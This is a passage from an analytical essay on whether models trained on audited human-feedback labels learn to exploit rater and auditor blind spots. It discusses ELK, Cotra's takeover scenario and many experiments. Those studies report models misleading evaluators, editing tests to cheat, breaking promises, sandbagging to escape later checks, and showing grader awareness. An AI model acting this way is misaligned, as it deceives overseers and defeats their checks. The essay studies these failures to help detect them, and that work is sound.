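Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out an early version of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. A predictor that forecasts this picture correctly must represent the tampering somehow. They therefore add a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

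People supply the training answers for cases simple enough that they can be sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter would do well on these cases. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents about the vault into terms a person understands. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Their answers match until something fools the camera and hides a theft, when the direct translator reports the theft but the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

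If the training answers are perfect, both reporters fit them equally well, and Christiano and colleagues focus mostly on how to get the direct translator anyway. But they note that if a person ever makes a mistake, training would favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. Once a checker has corrected the answers, the reporter that fits them best is one that simulates the person and the checker together.

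*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a commentary on the problem, explains that the term "human simulator" describes how the reporter reaches its answers. The reporter works out each answer itself, much as a person would, instead of reading it off the predictor, so it need not be trying to please people.

A model can only copy mistakes that it can predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls raters' mistakes "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" in his "List of Lethalities", which is quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. If he is right, the best explanation of people's ratings includes their errors, whatever learning method finds it, and it correctly predicts high scores for answers that exploit those errors.

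Yudkowsky's description can fit cleaned labels even better than raw ones, because an audit removes chance slips and leaves the shared blind spot.

Yudkowsky also claims that a system which perfectly learned and maximised people's ratings would kill them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, researchers John Wentworth and Eli Tyre discuss this claim. Wentworth points out that the claim is about a system that optimises hard for ratings, and leaves open whether training on labelled examples would produce one. He expects it would, because a system earns more reward in training by pursuing the ratings wherever they differ from what they are meant to measure.

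*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), by Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, applies similar reasoning to a system that understands its own training. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on many difficult tasks, largely by rewarding it when people approve of its work. Alex comes to understand how it was built and how its designers think. Because human judgement has systematic errors, deceiving the evaluators sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Training pushes Alex to take those opportunities while appearing safe at all times, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

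Her conclusion that this probably ends with AI systems seizing control depends on three assumptions she states: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, the training method keeps working as models grow, and developers take only basic precautions against a takeover.

In the *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra considers better feedback as a remedy, but her argument implies that more thoughtful raters would only change whom Alex has an incentive to manipulate. Thoughtful, well-informed people could judge how Alex treats less-informed ones, so that Alex would no longer be rewarded for telling the second group what it wanted to hear. But there will always be a best group of evaluators that the company could plausibly employ, and Alex could act as if that group were judging everything. If the Catholic Church had trained such a system in the 1400s, with the brightest scholars of the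 age as judges, complete honesty would still not have earned the most reward.

Cotra expects retrospective audits to shift the target in the same way. If researchers discover bad behaviour and lower its reward afterwards, Alex would aim for the reward recorded after all revisions. This is close to a pipeline-modelling policy, except that Alex does it knowingly. The argument from fit requires only that a model's answers match the cleaned labels, so it can apply to much less capable systems. However, it supports only the weaker prediction that the model will give wrong answers in the blind spot, not necessarily that it will deceive deliberately.

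### Networks that learn from very noisy labels

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong, so it is hard to see why a few thousand errors in 100,000 should matter. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 random labels for every correct one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were right, whereas pure guessing would get about 10 right. Their best network still identified 91% of the test digits. With ten random labels for each correct one, another network classified about 85% of photographs correctly into ten categories.

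Random labels do limited harm because they don't favour any particular wrong answer. Random labelling gives pictures of a seven each of the ten labels about equally often, so adding the correct labels makes "seven" the most common. Rolnick and colleagues also biased the wrong labels towards particular digits, and the networks still performed well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any other. In all these tests, the noise could depend on the digit but not on the individual picture.

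A preference comparison has only two possible labels, but training can still tolerate many random errors. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows, provided the noise is symmetric and its probability is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of categories. Symmetric noise replaces labels regardless of the item. With two categories, the limit is one half. If raters' errors were all random slips, an error rate of 10% would therefore make little difference in a large enough dataset, and cleaning would mainly reduce the amount of data needed.

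A blind spot breaks this symmetry, and the effect can be large. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) changed 20% of the labels on handwritten digits in two ways. A network still reached almost 100% accuracy when the changes were random, but only about 80% when they covered whole groups of similar images. They illustrate the second pattern with an annotator who sorts pictures into cats and dogs and marks every poodle as a cat.

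They explain the difference by comparing the network to a simpler method, which gives each new item the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the training data. With 15 neighbours and 10% of labels wrong at random, wrong labels form a majority about once in 30,000 cases. If 70% of the labels on some kind of question are wrong, as in the paracetamol example, they form a majority 95% of the time. A dataset can have a low overall error rate and still contain neighbourhoods like this.

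Drory and colleagues tested the comparison on images, and language models may generalise in less local ways. But an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) also suggests that both the number and the structure of errors matter. In that experiment, a strong model improved little on its supervisor when the supervisor's errors were very easy to predict.

The share of wrong labels does not cap the share of wrong answers once a policy has trained on the scores. Drory and colleagues found that changing 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by only about 20 points, so 3.77% wrong labels might lower it by only 3.77 points. But Wentworth argues that while scores can be slightly off everywhere without much harm, they must not be far off anywhere that optimisation can reach. Suppose one in a hundred of a policy's possible answers contains a mistake that raters and auditors both miss, and that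 these answers outscore all the correct ones. An answer picked at random has a 1% chance of containing the mistake, but the highest-scoring of 100 random answers has a 63% chance.

A developer might try to make the errors random again by hiring raters with very different backgrounds, so their biases cancel out. Cotra accepts that this could help somewhat, because a system that can't tell who is judging has less to gain from playing to one group's biases. But she expects a capable system to pick up cues about its evaluator, and otherwise to exploit weaknesses that almost everyone shares, such as a liking for flattery. Even a system too simple to do this would learn the errors that all the raters share.

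### The margin of error

Learning methods favour some patterns over others that fit the data equally well, a tendency called inductive bias. A policy that the method favours may therefore be learned even if it fits slightly worse than another. Christiano and colleagues rely on this in an appendix on avoiding data errors. They argue that if a training method would find the direct translator from perfect data, it would also find it from data with some sufficiently small amount of error. They call that amount the margin of error.

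They don't know how large the margin is, but they give a case in which it is easy to meet. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, training can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, since the examples would probably contain no errors. They also discuss collecting a billion answers without a single mistake, and think this may be achievable with realistic care. The error rates in the worked example are far too high for either standard. A rate of 3,770 in 100,000 is 377 times 1 in 10,000, and even 500 in 100,000 is 50 times that rate. But both standards amount to having no errors in the data, and the real margin could be much wider.

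We can illustrate the trade-off between simplicity and fit with the idea of description length. Imagine sending someone all 100,000 labels in a computer file. The file could contain a description of a policy, followed by a list of the comparisons where the labels differ from it. The policy that makes the whole file shortest gives the best balance between simplicity and fit. If $k$ labels out of $N$ differ, the list takes about

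$$N\left[-s \log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)\right] \text{ bits}, \qquad s = \frac{k}{N}$$

The next table gives the length of this list for the quality-tracking policy, which has to treat every wrong label as an exception.

| Labels | Wrong labels | Bits to list them | Bits per wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10,000 | 46,900 | 4.7 |
| Cleaned, correlation of 0.5 | 3,770 | 23,200 | 6.1 |
| Cleaned, independent mistakes | 500 | 4,500 | 9.1 |

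Each error takes more bits to list when errors are rarer, so the correlated audit removes 62% of the errors but only about half the bits needed to list them. The rater-modelling policy does worse on the same cleaned labels because it needs about 33,700 bits to list the 6,230 corrections.

The pipeline-modelling policy needs only a short list of exceptions, the 90 or so coincidences, which takes about 1,000 bits. Its own description may be longer than the quality-tracking policy's because it has to include the blind spot. Ignoring the coincidences, it produces the shorter file if its description is less than 23,200 bits longer.

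At eight bits a character, 23,200 bits is 2,900 characters, or about a page of text. Whether a page is enough to describe the blind spot depends on what raters and auditors miss. If they look for a warning about double dosing but never check the interval between doses, one sentence is enough, provided that the model already has the concepts, but a page may be too short to cover a thousand unrelated misconceptions that they share.

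The same calculation gives the number of wrong labels above which the pipeline-modelling policy has the shorter file. If that policy takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the quality-tracking policy, the two files are equally long when about 1,300 labels are wrong. The quality-tracking policy's file would be shorter with 500 surviving errors and longer with 3,770.

Collecting more labels from the same raters and auditors would tighten the margin. With a million labels and the same 10,000-bit difference, the margin would be about 860 wrong labels, which lowers the tolerable error rate from 1.3% to 0.09%. The number of wrong labels grows with the dataset, but the rule that predicts them has to be stated only once. Christiano and colleagues recommend improving data efficiency for a similar reason, since a method that learns from fewer examples can generally tolerate a higher error rate. They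 warn that some ways of improving it might favour the human simulator.

The figure for independent mistakes is harder to interpret. If the 500 surviving errors are chance slips, no short rule predicts them, so a pipeline-modelling policy would have to list them too and would have no advantage. But independent mistakes can still follow patterns. Suppose tone and length are unrelated, raters fall for a confident tone, and the auditor skims long answers. The surviving errors will be in answers that are both confident and long, and a model can learn that pattern.

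All of this is an idealised illustration. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that fits a network's parameters, does not measure the length of files, and a pattern that is short to write down may be hard for a network to learn. Developers can also stop training before a model reaches its best fit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to stop early: a strong model trained for too long on a weaker model's labels starts to fit the weaker model's mistakes.

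The quality-tracking policy may also be the more complicated of the two, in which case even perfect labels would not favour it. Christiano and colleagues regard this as the hardest case. The predictor might represent the world in concepts so unlike ours that translating them would be more complicated than imitating a person.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that, for questions people can answer themselves, a model that simply works out the answer should have the advantage over one that predicts people's answers. The second model has to reason much as people do and then take the extra step of predicting what they think, so its objective is more complex. But the paper also suggests that the more human biases show through in the data, the more likely a model is to learn to predict people's answers.

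Christiano and colleagues see data errors as a less fundamental obstacle than inductive bias, and they suggest several ways to stay within the margin. A developer could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. This removes much arbitrary disagreement, but it doesn't help with a blind spot, where people are confident and mistaken. A developer could also find the few labels that most affect how the model behaves in confusing cases, then discard them or relabel them more carefully. That might work well for a handful of stray errors. But no single label is likely to stand out among the blind spot's 3,680 similar errors, and the same people would probably give the same answers again.

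### Local biases without a model of the pipeline

A model could also fit the cleaned labels without representing raters or auditors, by tracking quality in general and picking up a few local biases, such as a preference for brisk dosing advice. In his conversation with Wentworth, Tyre similarly suggests that early in training a system has no clear model of the rating process and learns simpler lessons from individual examples, such as that harming people is bad. Some of those lessons may persist after the system can model the raters.

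Tyre points out that this requires the system to generalise, but only so far. It has to learn that stabbing people is wrong whatever the knife's handle is made of, without going on to treat every lesson as evidence about what raters reward.

The description-length calculation gives his suggestion some support. With 3,770 wrong labels, a rule that accounts for 100 of them shortens the list by about 470 bits, so it is worth including if it takes fewer than about 60 characters to state. A model could pick up such rules one at a time, and each would improve the fit straight away. A general model of what raters and auditors know would probably take far more bits to state, so it would be worth having only if it replaced many local rules. So we should expect one mainly where the surviving errors are numerous and varied but have a common cause, such as gaps in most people's knowledge of medicine.

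On prompts like those in the training data, the two kinds of policy give the same answers, including the two-hour answer about paracetamol, but they could differ on a new topic. Suppose neither raters nor auditors know whether two herbal remedies are safe together, and no training label covers the question. A policy with a local bias about dosing intervals might still answer correctly, using what the model learned from medical texts before any human feedback. A policy with a general model of the pipeline would give whatever answer the raters and auditors would accept.

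Cotra is sceptical that inductive bias will keep a system honest. She considers several arguments that it might, including that telling the truth is simpler than maintaining a deception. She accepts that this simplicity could be enough if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception, but she expects people's blind spots to make the gap in reward larger than that.

Another hope, similar to Tyre's, is that a system might learn early on, while it is still easy to catch, that clever tricks are bad, and keep the lesson. Cotra replies that it could just as well learn some other habit that happens to go with early success. Even if it did learn an aversion to tricks, she doubts this would survive consistent rewards for deception. She also rejects the comparison with an impressionable child, because a language model has already learned a lot about the world, perhaps including how its own training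 works, before human feedback begins.

Some researchers also point out that gradient descent has often generalised better than theory predicted. Cotra interprets this to mean that it has been surprisingly good at finding models that earn high reward, which is not very reassuring when the behaviour that earns high reward is not good behaviour. She would change her mind if researchers could repeatedly predict how trained models would fall short of the highest reward. For example, they might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead.

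Her reply about simplicity depends on how much worse an honest policy fits the labels, and cleaning can change that. In the worked example, the quality-tracking policy fits the raw labels 10 percentage points worse than the best policy. The gap is 3.77 points after the correlated audit, and would be 0.5 points if the mistakes were independent. A small enough gap would be within the margin of error.

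Cotra's replies also address the hope that a system would give up reward to be honest. A policy with the right local biases gives up almost no reward, because it agrees with the labels in the blind spot even though they are wrong. Researchers therefore can't use training reward to distinguish it from a policy with a general model of the pipeline. They would have to test the trained system on blind spots that its training labels never covered.

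## Whether trained models learn what their graders reward

Experimenters can tell a policy with a few local biases from one with a general model of raters and auditors only in situations where the two would answer differently. They can change what a model believes about its grader, which may be a person, a reward model or a set of automated tests, and see whether its answers change. They can also look for errors that the grader would reward but training never did.

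In an extension of the paracetamol example, a trained model reads that auditors have started to check dosing intervals. It later gets an unrelated question on which raters and auditors would both accept a wrong answer.

| Policy | Paracetamol answer after the news | Answer to the unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-tracking | Four hours, as before | Correct |
| Local bias towards brisk dosing advice | Two hours, as before | Usually correct |
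| General model of raters and auditors | Switches from two hours to four | The wrong answer they would accept |

Both tests have weaknesses. A model whose only goal is to help users may infer that they want whatever the grader rewards, and change its answers accordingly. And a model can exploit an unfamiliar grader error only if it has some information about the error, so a model that doesn't exploit it may lack that information.

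### A model taught 52 grading errors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran both tests on a model they had deliberately trained to please reward models. They began by inventing 52 errors. Reward models supposedly preferred recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate made no sense, and Python code that broke the language's usual naming style. They also supposedly marked down answers that advised seeing a doctor. Training then had three stages:

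1. **Documents.** The researchers continued the training of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on invented paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and similar texts. In these texts the 52 errors were real, and a fictional Oxford study had catalogued them. Nothing at this stage rewarded the model for using the errors.
2. **Demonstrations.** They trained it on answers that exploited 47 of the errors wherever possible. They removed conversations in which any of the other five could have come up.
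3. **Reinforcement learning.** They rewarded it with a simulated reward model that made the 47 errors and was indifferent to the other five.

To test how far the habit had spread, the researchers gave the model ordinary chat requests and had another Claude model check the answers. After training on the documents alone, the model exploited the errors about as often as the original Haiku did. After the later training stages, it exploited the 47 errors much more often, and the five held-out ones too. One of those five was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. The model had read about this preference but had never seen it demonstrated or been rewarded for following it.

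The researchers also told the model about new reward-model errors at test time. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favored code blocks, and then asked about a different article, on solar panels. The model put part of its answer in a pointless code block. To check that it wasn't just suggestible, they used similar articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. Before the demonstrations, the model was no more likely to follow the supposed preferences of reward models than those of other groups, but the difference grew as training went on.

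All 52 errors came from the same fictional study, so the model could have exploited the held-out five by learning to do whatever that study listed. The errors announced in the news articles are evidence against this explanation, because the study had not included them. When the researchers repeated the later training without the documents, the model showed much less of this behaviour, so it had apparently been relying on what it knew about graders.

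So a language model can acquire a general policy of giving graders what they reward. But the researchers told this one about the errors and then trained it to exploit nearly all of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce such a policy. In the worked example, fewer than 4% of the cleaned labels are wrong, and no document lists the errors. Raters and auditors haven't noticed the errors they share, so internet text is less likely to describe them than a well-known bias such as a preference for long answers. A capable model might still infer some of them from what it has learned about medicine and about how little medicine most people know.

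Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal what it was doing, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them how it was trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and found the invented documents after 1.5 to 31 hours of researchers' time. These documents made up one in 10,000 of the texts they received. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed after more than 70 hours. Real training data would probably contain no such documents, so a similar policy that arose by accident could be harder to find.

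### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

An earlier experiment used fairly standard RLHF, and nobody told the model what its evaluators would miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

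For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained one on judgements of similar arguments, made by people with no time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

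They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and ten students to judge the programs, on 250 questions for each task. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and did not know whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
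|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the models' answers in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in correctness don't affect the comparison. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

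After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote, although training had never used those tests. Evaluators put in as much effort as before, or slightly more. When the researchers rewarded models for correctness itself, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often, so flaws in the original reward probably caused these problems.

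These results give some support to the first two steps of the argument about cleaned labels, since training on a flawed reward did push models towards answers that people wrongly accept. But they don't show whether the models learned a local bias or a general model of the evaluators. A local bias could be enough, because a program that handles simple inputs will pass most simple tests, whoever wrote them, and adding quotations will make many arguments look better. Wen and colleagues also didn't change the models' beliefs about their evaluators. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and may have contained too little information about people to do anything more sophisticated.

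The evaluators' tight deadlines matter too, since an auditor with an hour and a search engine would presumably catch some of the invented evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test evaluators of differing ability, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors a good audit would miss.

### Models that reason about their graders

More recently, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) looked for signs that large models come to think about grading without anyone teaching them to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, they examined o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lies outside the task as described.

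Metagaming became more common during this training, both on tests of ability and on tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On the alignment tests, o3 remarked that it might be in such a test in 20.6% of cases, up from 2%. It also searched more often for the program that would grade it. Metagaming also grew on tasks where reasoning length hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. OpenAI has seen the same trend in newer training runs.

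In some of the published examples, o3's reasoning mentions a later check as well as the immediate score. On a coding task it could not honestly complete, its reasoning included the question of whether hidden tests would detect its workaround. On another task, its reasoning raised the option of using a forbidden tool and rejected it partly because someone might inspect the record. This resembles what we would expect from a policy that models auditors as well as raters, but the researchers picked these examples to illustrate the behaviour.

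A model can think about its grader without acting on the thought. On one test, o3 reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour ended up about where it started. The researchers found very little successful cheating across the training tasks, and they could not tell from o3's written reasoning why it misbehaved when it did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a stronger effect on behaviour. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made models exploit flawed tasks more often on all but one of its evaluations, though its researchers could not tell whether trained models think more about such exploits or are just more likely to write the thoughts down.

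### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change a model's beliefs and measure how it then behaves. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents about what various parties prefer. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they think will look good.

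The documents always set two parties against each other, because a model told only that its grader likes a certain style of code might assume that users like it as well. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a particular style and the other party prefers the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The researchers measure the difference between the copies as

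$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1 - p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1 - p_2}$$

where $p_1$ is how often the first copy uses the style, believing that the grader wants it, and $p_2$ is how often the second copy does, believing that the other party wants it. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader. Raising $e$ to the power $\Delta$ gives the factor by which the odds of using the style go up when the grader is the one who wants it.

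Researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified that party every time. On three other evaluations, it wrongly indicated that a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

They then applied it to four stages of o3's training, using matters of taste such as single or double quotation marks. The pull towards the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew as training went on. The model's choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

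The most striking results concern honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but then needs the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

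| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. At the late stage, the copy that believed finishing was rewarded broke its promise about as often as the model had before reading any documents. The late model may therefore have already been behaving as if its grader mainly rewarded finished work. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

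This is good evidence, by the first test, that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes its grader rewards, even though nobody intended to teach it that. But it comes from a single training run and from versions of o3 without the released model's safety training. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked. The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code, and a policy that tracks such a program doesn't necessarily track what human raters and auditors would accept, which is harder to predict.

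Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. They measured how much the grader's supposed preference changed the models' use of a Python shorthand for building lists, which had nothing to do with the cheating. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating had made both models more responsive to grader preferences in general.

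Commercial models show signs of the same thing. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.8 describes signs of grader awareness in the model's internal activity in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is stronger evidence than written remarks because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

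Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which Claude Mythos Preview got hold of a task's correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In this single incident, the model gave up some of its score to get past a later check, which a model aiming only for the highest score would have had no reason to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which had broken into another company's servers during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored.

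### Cheating that stays local

Other experiments fit better with the idea that models pick up narrow habits. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then tested it on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on short programming problems, but only slightly on larger software projects and on written tasks with an exploitable scoring rule.

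A model that had learned to look for whatever its grader rewards should have cheated more in all three settings. The written tasks are a weak test of this because the model already cheated on them often before the training, leaving less room for an increase. Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation. After training on the same coding tasks, these versions had learned to cheat on code but still cheated less than the ordinary model on the written tasks, so rewarding cheating on code had not removed the rule's effect there.

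Kimi K2.5's small shift also suggests that a model can learn to cheat without developing a strong general interest in graders. However, the invented documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company. Redwood's researchers had independently noticed that the training seemed to affect Kimi less deeply than gpt-oss-120b. How general the habit becomes may therefore depend on the model and on how long and intensively it is trained.

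Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on context. They point out that a model might reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training but rely on simple rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary conversation. If so, we can infer little from the coding evidence about medical questions like the paracetamol one, where training depends on people's preferences.

### Knowledge that survives training on wrong answers

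A model that gives a wrong answer may still hold information about the right one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by training models to give correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and systematically wrong ones when "Bob" did. In the arithmetic version, they trained the models to call a sum correct in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high. The team trained eight models on each of 12 sets of questions.

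They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the right answers in Alice's prompts. On Bob's prompts, the probes usually still indicated the truth when the model's own output was wrong. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0% matches a probe trained to give Bob's answers and 100% matches one trained on the truth. The best kind of probe scored 89%, and 75% when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

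The second figure matters more for auditing, because people can supply reliable answers only to questions they find easy. If a policy that models the feedback pipeline represents the truth internally in the same way, a developer might be able to use a probe to recover what the raters and auditors missed. The probe would not show whether the policy had a general model of the pipeline or only a local bias, because the policy could know the right answer in either case.

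The quirky models were unusual because their training required them to retain that knowledge for Alice's prompts. A model trained on a shared blind spot is never rewarded there for being right, although it may still retain the truth from pretraining. Wen and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they used a probe to detect incorrect programs. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. They used a different kind of probe, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Their model may also have had no internal representation of its programs' errors, in which case there was nothing for the probe to detect.

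Later studies have tried other ways to uncover hidden knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity, though a single secret word is a much easier target than a thousand misconceptions that nobody has listed. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model that has access to the same internal information and reports on it.

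### Whether cleaner labels change the outcome

None of these experiments varied how thoroughly auditors cleaned the labels and then measured the resulting policy. In the closest experiment, by Wen and colleagues, models misled people much less when the reward was perfectly accurate. But that reward contained no errors, so the result doesn't show how models would behave after a partial clean-up.

Their two reward models for the reading task offer a rough comparison of more and less careful labels. One learned from the labels of people who had unlimited time to judge the arguments, and the other from those of anonymous visitors to a website. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 points with the first model and 23.5 with the second. If careful judgement had removed most of the errors that training exploits, the first increase should have been much smaller. But the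 two sets of labels came from different tasks and different people, and no auditor had corrected either set. To test the effect of cleaning, researchers would have to audit one set of labels to different depths, train a model on each version, and test each model on errors that its labels never covered.

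## What happens when the auditors are audited in turn

A developer who suspects that an audit missed something can have the audit itself audited. A second auditor checks the labels that the first one let stand, a third checks what the second let stand, and so on. But each new auditor has blind spots too, so it is unclear how much the developer gains by carrying on. This regress combines three claims:

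1. Each new audit leaves behind the errors that every reviewer so far has missed.
2. However long the chain of reviewers, nobody has checked the last one.
3. The policy that best fits the final labels is one that predicts what the whole chain will let stand, so extra reviewers only change what the policy has to predict.

These claims don't stand or fall together. A chain could remove every error, for example, even though nobody had checked the last reviewer.

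### A floor under the number of errors

As with a single audit, the first claim fails if the developer always replaces the old label with the new one, because the final labels are then the last auditor's. It holds if the developer drops disputed comparisons or has a third party settle every dispute correctly. The calculations below assume such a third party.

The correlated audit in the worked example left 3,770 wrong labels. Auditors with exactly the same blind spot would remove only the 90 or so coincidences among them, but real auditors differ somewhat in what they know. Suppose that 2,000 of the 3,770 are errors that every available auditor makes, and that each further audit finds half of the rest. The number of wrong labels after $n$ further audits is then

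$$S_n = F + \frac{S_0 - F}{2^n}$$

where $S_0$ is the starting number, 3,770, and $F$ is the number of errors that every auditor makes, 2,000.

| Further audits | Errors found by the latest audit | Wrong labels left | Share that every auditor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,770 | 53% |
| 1 | 885 | 2,885 | 69% |
| 2 | 440 | 2,440 | 82% |
| 3 | 220 | 2,220 | 90% |
| 4 | 110 | 2,110 | 95% |
| 5 | 55 | 2,055 | 97% |

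Each further audit of the auditors reduces the number of errors, but never below a floor of 2,000. Each error also takes more judgements to find as the number approaches that floor. If each audit covers all 100,000 comparisons, the first further audit takes about 113 judgements per error found and the fifth takes about 1,800.

There may be no floor. If $F$ is zero, two further audits would leave about 940 wrong labels and twelve would leave about one. The floor also depends on which auditors are available. If none of them has ever heard of a minimum interval between paracetamol doses, the floor could include every label that depends on that interval, and adding a single pharmacist would remove those labels from it.

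### Nobody checks the last reviewer

The second claim is true of any finite chain, including those ending in a supreme court or a company's outside accountants. But a reviewer whom nobody has checked may still be right. Training depends on the labels, not on the developer's reasons for trusting them. If the last audit removed every error, the quality-tracking policy would fit the data perfectly, even though nobody could prove the labels were correct.

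In practice, the developer can't tell how high the floor is. In the example, the five further audits find 885, 440, 220, 110 and 55 errors. A developer who sees the yield halve each time might reasonably predict that about 55 errors are left, but the true number is 2,055. The other 2,000 errors are the floor, and they don't affect the yields because no auditor finds them.

Developers can test auditors by planting labels they know are wrong. This measures carelessness well, but it is unlikely to reveal errors that everybody makes, because whoever plants an error has to recognise it as one. If the person planting errors knows something the auditors don't, that person should probably be doing the audit.

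### Predicting a longer chain

To fit the labels, a policy only has to predict the final verdict. In the example, that verdict is correct unless every reviewer was wrong, so a policy can predict it by judging quality and adding a rule for what everyone misses, without representing how many reviewers there were. The third claim therefore doesn't depend on the policy simulating a rater, six auditors and a third party. Such a policy would be very complicated, and training would presumably find something simpler.

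Adding reviewers can complicate the rule that describes the surviving errors, depending on how the reviewers differ. Suppose raters fall for a confident tone, the first auditor skims long answers, and the second knows little about children's doses. If these weaknesses are unrelated, the surviving errors are in long, confident answers about children's doses. Each reviewer adds a condition to the rule and reduces the number of errors it explains, so a long enough chain could leave a rule that isn't worth learning. Misconceptions that nearly everyone holds don't complicate the rule, because a belief shared by seven people takes no more words to describe than one shared by two.

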